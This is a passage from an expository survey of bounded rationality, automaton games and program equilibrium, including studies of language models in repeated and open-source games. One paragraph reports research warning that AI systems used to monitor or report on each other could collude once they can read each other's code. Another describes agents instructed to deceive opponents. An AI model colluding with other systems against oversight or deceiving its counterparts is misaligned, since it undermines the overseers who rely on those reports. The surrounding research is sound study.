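Even the gifts disappear when players prefer machines with fewer transitions as well as fewer states. Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, study such players, who want to spend less effort monitoring each other. In equilibrium, each state has only one transition leading out of it, so the machine moves to the same next state whatever the other player does. Since neither player's action affects what the other does later, both choose the best action for the current round, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is always to defect.

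What the players can observe also matters. In one of the book's examples, player 1 can take a safe payoff of 2, leaving player 2 with nothing, or trust player 2 to divide the proceeds. Player 2 can then give player 1 a payoff of 3 and keep 1, or the reverse. If player 1 could see player 2's plan in every round, patient players could sustain trust. But if player 1 learns what player 2 would do only by trusting, there is no equilibrium with trust. A player 2 who always honors that trust needs only one state, so player 1 also needs only one, and with one state player 1 cannot punish cheating. Muto (2014), in *Strategic complexity in repeated extensive games*, recovers cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with sequential moves by using a complexity measure that also accounts for how a strategy responds to information within a round.

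Randomizing over machines has a still larger effect. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, prove that the Folk Theorem holds again if players can choose their machines at random and must trade off the cost of states against their payoffs, however small that cost becomes. In their equilibrium, the players first punish each other, so that the punishing states are in use. They then play a long prearranged sequence, called the babbling phase, before settling into the cycle that yields the desired payoffs. The cycle reuses randomly chosen states from the babbling phase. These states allow more than one action, so a player who knew which they were could exploit them. A player is unlikely to guess them, and learning them during the game would take a machine too large to be worth its cost.

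Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, objects that Rubinstein's players drop their threats without considering how the other player will respond. In Chen's *lean equilibrium*, a player simplifies a strategy only if the resulting pair of strategies would still be a Nash equilibrium in terms of payoffs. Two grim machines form a lean equilibrium, because a player who switched to always cooperating would give the other a reason to defect. Chen's requirement seems right for a country that disbands its army in public, but it is less convincing when the other side cannot see the change, since a grim machine behaves exactly like a machine that always cooperates if the other player never defects.

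### When the game has a last round

Complexity costs can also create cooperation. Rubinstein shows this with a game of at most T rounds. In each round, both players choose whether to stop or continue, and the game ends as soon as either player stops. If both continue, each earns 3 for that round. If only one stops, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If both stop, each earns 1.

With T = 21, two players who always continue earn 63 each, but in the only equilibrium outcome both stop in the first round and earn 1. Each player would like to stop in the last round, because doing so earns 5 instead of 3. But a player who expects the other to stop in the last round does better to stop one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

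A machine that always continues needs one state, whereas a machine that stops in round *t* needs *t* states to count to *t*. Stopping in the last round gains 2 but takes T − 1 extra states. If T = 21 and each state lowers the payoff by 0.1, the 20 extra states cancel the gain, and continuing to the end becomes an equilibrium. Stopping immediately is still an equilibrium too. The penalty for states supports cooperation here by making it wasteful to count down to a betrayal, whereas in the infinitely repeated game it undermined cooperation by making unused threats wasteful.

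A limit on the number of states has a similar effect, since players who cannot count to T cannot plan to stop there. The game theorist Abraham Neyman surveys results on such limits in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. In 1985 he proved that cooperation is possible even when the limit is much larger than the number of rounds. If the Prisoner's Dilemma lasts for a large enough fixed number of rounds, and the limit grows only polynomially with that number, there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate nearly all the time. They begin by exchanging random messages encoded as strings of C's and D's. If a player fails to repeat a message correctly, both defect for the rest of the game. A player needs many states to be ready for every possible message, and one who uses some of those states to count to the end instead risks losing cooperation for a small gain in the last round.

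Rubinstein doubts that any of this resolves the paradox. He finds it artificial for players to use their moves as a code, and he doesn't think that trouble with counting explains why people keep going. He doubts that people would stop immediately even in a short game, with all the time and talent they need. He also isn't persuaded by an older proposal that players ignore small gains. Players who ignore gains of up to 2 will continue to the end of the stopping game, but they will also cooperate when T = 1, which is a single Prisoner's Dilemma. He thinks the real problem is that people don't ordinarily reason by induction the way mathematicians do, but he leaves open what they do instead.

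### The cost of choosing a machine

A player in the machine game has to weigh payoff against complexity across all possible machines. This may well be harder than choosing a strategy in the ordinary repeated game, which is odd for a model of limited reasoning. Rubinstein concedes the difficulty but doesn't find it odd, because people often think hard about what instructions to give someone with limited abilities, who may be their own later self. His 1986 paper also makes clear that it covers the effort of operating a rule, not the effort of finding the best one.

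Computers can efficiently find the best reply to a known machine with *m* states because, as Hernández and Solan note, the task amounts to solving a Markov decision problem with *m* states. It is harder to explain how a player would come to know the other's machine.

In other models, payoffs depend on computation itself. Halpern and Pass study games in which each player chooses a Turing machine, an idealized general-purpose computer, and payoffs can depend on the complexity of the machines as well as on the actions. Chen also mentions a model by Fortnow and Santhanam in which a player's payoff shrinks with the time the machine takes to compute an action. These models account for the computation a machine does to work out what to play, but not for the player's effort in choosing the machine, so the original objection applies to that choice as well.

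### Evidence from people and language models

Rubinstein considers it a merit that the model's results depend on the measure of complexity, because the measure should reflect what players find difficult. To study this difficulty, Oprea (2020), in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, paid people to carry out rules based on automata theory, then measured how much they would pay to avoid doing it again. Participants had a substantial aversion to complexity and would consistently pay more to avoid rules with certain characteristics. This supports Rubinstein's basic assumption and supplies some of the evidence that Simon asked for. But the amount they would pay also depended on their experience with a rule, how it was presented, and whether they carried it out mentally or physically. Counting states cannot capture these differences, because the rule stays the same.

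Researchers have also begun to study how language models play repeated games in similar terms. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) had models describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code that chooses C or D based on the history of play. This is close to choosing a machine before the game starts, except that the code can use the full history and is not penalized for length.

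Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, work in the opposite direction and infer programs from play. They took an existing dataset of people playing 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against bots with exploitable habits, and had language models play the same bots. They then ran an automated search for programs that predict the players' moves, favoring programs that are easy to understand. Like Rubinstein's machines, these programs update an internal state after every round, but they produce probabilities instead of a definite action. The simplest program that fit Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro well tracked the opponent in a more sophisticated way than the corresponding program for humans. Because the researchers imposed the preference for simplicity, the result doesn't show that either kind of player economizes on complexity.

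Memory length is easier to vary directly. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models play four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two past rounds, but 20.6% of the time with 80. In the other 10 combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more throughout.

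Two rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma can go in 16 ways, and 80 rounds in about 10⁴⁸. A longer history therefore allows more complicated strategies but doesn't require them, since a player who sees 80 rounds can still ignore all but the last two. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length, cooperation recovered substantially, so length alone does not explain the decline. They suggest that a stray defection provokes retaliation, and that the record of both then remains visible for many rounds, making trust harder to restore. A short memory would work somewhat like another machine in Rubinstein's book, which punishes a defection for three rounds and then cooperates again.

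The models' style of reasoning also matters. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all taken from a public goods game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rose in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points. But the examples nearly always ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of the reasoning.

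## Predicting an opponent: sampling outcomes and reading programs

In the machine games of the previous section, players are assumed to know which machine they face. More often, each player has to predict what the other will do. Rubinstein's book contains two models that handle this circularity in opposite ways. In one, players choose based on how each action turned out, without reasoning about each other. In the other, each player is a computer program that can read the other's code.

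### Trying each action once

Rubinstein developed the sampling model with the economist Martin Osborne. A player tries each available action once and adopts the one with the best result. Suppose action *a* yields 0 or 2 and action *b* yields 1 or 3, with equal probability. The player chooses *a* only if *a* yields 2 and *b* yields 1, which happens with probability 1/4. Someone who maximized the expected payoff would always choose *b*.

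In a game, the results depend on the opponent. An equilibrium of the model is a set of probabilities, one for each action, that reproduces itself. If opponents choose their actions with these probabilities, a player who tries each action once, against a separately drawn opponent each time, also chooses among them with these probabilities.

For example, suppose *a* pays 2 against *a* and 4 against *b*, while *b* pays 3 against *a* and 1 against *b*. Let *p* be the probability that an opponent chooses *a*. The player prefers *b* only if the opponents in both trials choose *a*, which has probability *p*². In equilibrium, *p* = 1 − *p*², so *p* is about 0.62. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, where both actions have the same expected payoff, *p* is 0.75.

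One interpretation of the sampling is a large population in which newcomers try each action once and then stick with the action that did best. Rubinstein prefers to treat it as a mental process in which the player imagines one outcome for each action, with probabilities that match how opponents actually behave.

Sampling can lead players to choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does. In one of the book's examples, two traders each start with two units of a good and decide how many to give to the other. Each unit is worth 1 to the trader who starts with it and 3 to the other. The table shows the payoff to the trader who chooses the row.

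| | Other gives 0 | Other gives 1 | Other gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give 0** | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **Give 1** | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **Give 2** | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Giving nothing is best whatever the other trader does, so the only Nash equilibrium has no trade. No trade is also an equilibrium of the sampling model, but the model has another equilibrium in which traders give nothing about 52% of the time, one unit 28% of the time and both units 20% of the time. A trader who meets a generous partner when giving one unit, and a stingy partner when giving nothing, concludes that giving is better. Both traders benefit from these mistakes, earning about 3.4 on average instead of 2. The effect requires at least three actions, so it cannot produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only two.

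Rubinstein also applies the model to a game in which the players take turns. Player 1 can stop, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 0, or pass the move to player 2. Player 2 can then stop, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0 and player 2 a payoff of 3, or continue, which gives each a payoff of 2. Since player 2 would stop, player 1 should stop immediately. In the sampling equilibrium, however, each player stops with a probability of only about 0.59. As the number of rounds grows, the probability that player 1 stops immediately falls toward zero.

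Rubinstein himself objects to this apparent way around the backward reasoning that ruled out cooperation in the previous section's stopping game. Player 2 finds continuing better than stopping only by imagining, when considering whether to stop, that player 1 has already ended the game, in which case player 2 would have no decision to make. The model treats players as choosing complete plans at the same time, so they ignore what the order of moves reveals. A player 2 who took this into account would compare 3 with 2 and always stop, and player 1 would then stop too.

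### Programs that recognize themselves

In the book's chapter on computability, each player is a program that receives the full text of the other player's program and computes an action from it. Many of the chapter's ideas come from the economists Ken Binmore and Luca Anderlini. Rubinstein follows J. V. Howard in presenting a program that recognizes itself, and he refers readers to earlier work by R. Preston McAfee.

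Rubinstein compares several reasons for cooperating in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The rule "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates" fails as an instruction because, when both players follow it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with it. The rule "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" avoids this problem, provided that a program can check whether another program is a copy of itself.

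It is not obvious that a program can do this. The program doesn't receive its own text as an input, and it cannot simply contain a full copy, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. The solution is to store only part of the text and use it twice. In outline, the program has four commands:

1. Write down a stored text, which consists of commands 2, 3 and 4.
2. Check that the opponent's program has four commands and that the last three match the stored text.
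3. Check that the opponent's first command is an instruction to write down that same text.
4. If both checks succeed, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The stored text leaves out command 1, so it doesn't have to contain itself. Command 1 is "write down" followed by the stored text, so the program can check command 1 too.

If both players submit this program, the two programs match, so both players cooperate and earn 3. If one player submits any other program, the opponent defects and that player earns at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and defecting always yields more against a given action, because a player who changes programs also changes what the opponent does. The same construction works in other two-player games for any outcome where each player can punish the other enough to leave them no better off for deviating.

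### Can a program always find the best reply?

Rubinstein also asks whether a program could be rational in the more familiar sense of always choosing the best reply to what the opponent's program will do. A program could run the opponent's program to find out, but if the opponent's program does the same, neither ever finishes. The model therefore needs a default action for a player whose program never halts, and whether a program can be rational in this sense depends on that action.

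In the Battle of the Sexes, two players earn something only if they choose the same action. Player 1 prefers to match on *a*, and player 2 on *b*. Suppose first that either player takes *b* by default if their program never halts. Player 1 can submit a program that simulates the opponent's program and copies its action. If the simulation never ends, neither program halts, so both players take *b*, which is still player 1's best reply.

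Suppose player 1's default is *a* and player 2's is *b*. Player 2 can submit a program that simulates player 1's program and does the opposite. If player 1's program halts, player 1's action is wrong. If it never halts, neither does player 2's, so both players take their default actions, which don't match. So no program for player 1 is always right. More generally, each player has a program that always finds the best reply if the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium.

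Repeated games have a similar problem. A finite automaton always has a best reply that is also a finite automaton. But *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* shows that in many repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Turing machine can play some strategies to which no Turing machine can play a best reply.

Rubinstein doubts that such impossibility results do much to justify the study of bounded rationality. He thinks the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on time, machine size and the ability to compute and observe. The example above gives this view some support. Player 2's contrarian program works only because it can take as long as it needs to simulate player 1's. If both programs had to answer by a deadline, the result would depend on which could simulate the other in time.

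### Cooperating with more than exact copies

Programs that cooperate only with their copies are very fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that such a program defects against a copy that differs only by an added comment, even though the comment doesn't affect what the code does. Nakayama generalized Howard's program to also recognize similar programs as kin, but this still requires a definition of kinship.

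Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave the idea its current name and extended it to any number of players. Each program compares the texts of all the programs. If one player's text differs, the other programs choose actions that hold that player's payoff as low as possible. With this threat, the players can sustain any payoffs they could achieve by choosing their actions independently, as long as each gets at least what the punishment would leave them. The result resembles the Folk Theorem for repeated games, but the game is played only once. The approach is still fragile because it relies on comparing texts.

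#### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use programs that reason about the opponent's behavior instead of comparing texts. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the axioms are sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

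The outcome is less clear when FairBot plays against itself, since each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. Under the theorem, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot." If it is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so the statement is true. The system can prove this implication from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable, and both programs cooperate.

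FairBot thus resembles the instruction that Rubinstein found unworkable, but its condition, "my opponent provably cooperates", selects one outcome, while "my opponent cooperates" allows two. Versions of FairBot written in different programming languages also cooperate with each other. A version that only searches for proofs up to a fixed length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

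FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so earns 3 when it could earn 4. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which before cooperating also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates.

#### Cooperation by simulation

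Proofs are hard to find for programs that are difficult to interpret, such as large neural networks. Simulating the opponent avoids this problem, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. Oesterheld (2018) solves this in *Robust program equilibrium* with a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent's response to it and copies the result.

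When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each has a chance of stopping. With ε = 0.1, the chain contains ten programs on average. The last one cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that action, and so on back to the start, so the two players always cooperate. A player who switches to always defecting earns 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3ε on average. With the payoffs used here, this is less than the 3 earned from mutual cooperation as long as ε is below 2/3. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with simulations taking the place of earlier rounds.

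In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld shows that the simulating program also achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot, and with PrudentBot if PrudentBot tolerates the simulating program's occasional cooperation with a defector. The program that cooperates only with copies of itself ends in mutual defection with FairBot and PrudentBot, and it defects against the simulating program too. So programmers can choose different methods and still achieve cooperation, as long as nobody requires an exact copy.

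Simulation becomes harder with more players. In a three-player game, each program may need to simulate two others. With ε = 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the process may never end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, would avoid this, but a program that detects a defection may be unable to determine who defected first and whom to punish.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve the problem in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same random sequence, which determines how many further levels of simulation to run. Each program passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates, so every branch of the simulation ends. The programs can then sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than being punished would. Without shared randomness, simulation cannot support every outcome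 that Tennenholtz's comparison of program texts can.

#### Seeing only part of the program

All these methods assume that players can see each other's code in full. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption by giving each program a set of probabilities for what the opponent's program might be. These can range from identifying the opponent's code exactly to giving no information about it, in which case the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In the paper's experiments, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged as more successful programs spread through a population.

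Duclaux and colleagues see this as a potential danger. Some safety methods rely on AI systems to challenge or report on one another, and cooperation between those systems would be collusion. They conclude that designers should control how much such systems can learn about each other.

### Language models as readers

For a long time, programs were poor at interpreting unfamiliar code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers did not use it and played at random.

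Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models do better. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when comments and informative class names were removed, and 84% of the time when all names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings. So superficial changes that would defeat Rubinstein's self-recognizing program made little difference to o4-mini. But the test is easier than the problem a player faces, because it doesn't require distinguishing a program that always cooperates from one that would retaliate.

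Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs for both players. Each run had ten stages, and at each stage the programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game. Before writing a new program, the model could inspect the opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran each experiment ten times.

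The programs analyzed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. Yet in later stages, a judge model classified only 9.9% of strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. Kimi K2 apparently adapted to the opponent between stages and wrote programs that responded to the opponent's moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, and agents told to deceive did not substantially outperform their opponents. Since tit-for-tat can support cooperation over ten rounds without reading any code, the experiment provides little evidence about whether readable code would be enough to support cooperation in a single round.

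Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, used o4-mini to search for best replies. The model read one player's program, wrote a reply for the other and revised it using test results. The players then swapped roles. Holding one program fixed at a time avoids the endless loop of mutual prediction. The method quickly found the best outcome in three coordination games, including one where each player could lose 30 points from a mismatch and the best outcome gave each 11. It was unstable in a more complex task where two agents had to collect food together on a grid. The players had the same interests in all these tasks, so neither had a reason to exploit the other.

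Glass replaces the programs with strategies in plain English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the recipient or keeps everything. A language model reads both players' strategies and determines which choice the dictator's strategy implies. Glass tested nine strategies against each other and themselves, for 81 decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 made the original decisions, and two other models agreed with it on 79 and 78 of them.

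The highest-scoring strategy, Mirror, shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. It scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. When two Mirrors meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with their instructions, the ambiguity Rubinstein identified. The language model chose sharing. Glass notes that this choice reflects the model's disposition, not the strategy, so Mirror could in principle fail with a different reader. The ranking also depends on which nine strategies were in the tournament, because for any strategy someone could write another that recognizes it and treats it differently.

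### Embedded agency

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. Traditional models place the agent outside its environment. It acts through a known connection, can model the environment in every detail and doesn't need to reason about itself. The online version, *Embedded Agency (full-text version)*, lists four complications for embedded agents: they have no well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they consist of parts similar to their environment.

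Rubinstein's model of programs captures part of the problem with channels. In an ordinary game, a player affects the outcome only through an action, but a program that others can read also affects the outcome through its text. If both players submit the same program, its response to a copy of itself determines both actions. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example of an agent whose much larger environment contains other copies of it. The self-recognizing program also shows that an agent can refer to itself without an infinite regress.

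The model leaves out most of the other difficulties. A Turing machine has unlimited memory and time and receives an exact description of its opponent, so it always has enough room to represent its world. It cannot rewrite itself, and it has no parts with conflicting goals. Later models are more realistic because they limit the length of proofs and allow only partial information about the opponent, but a player outside the game still chooses the program before it runs.
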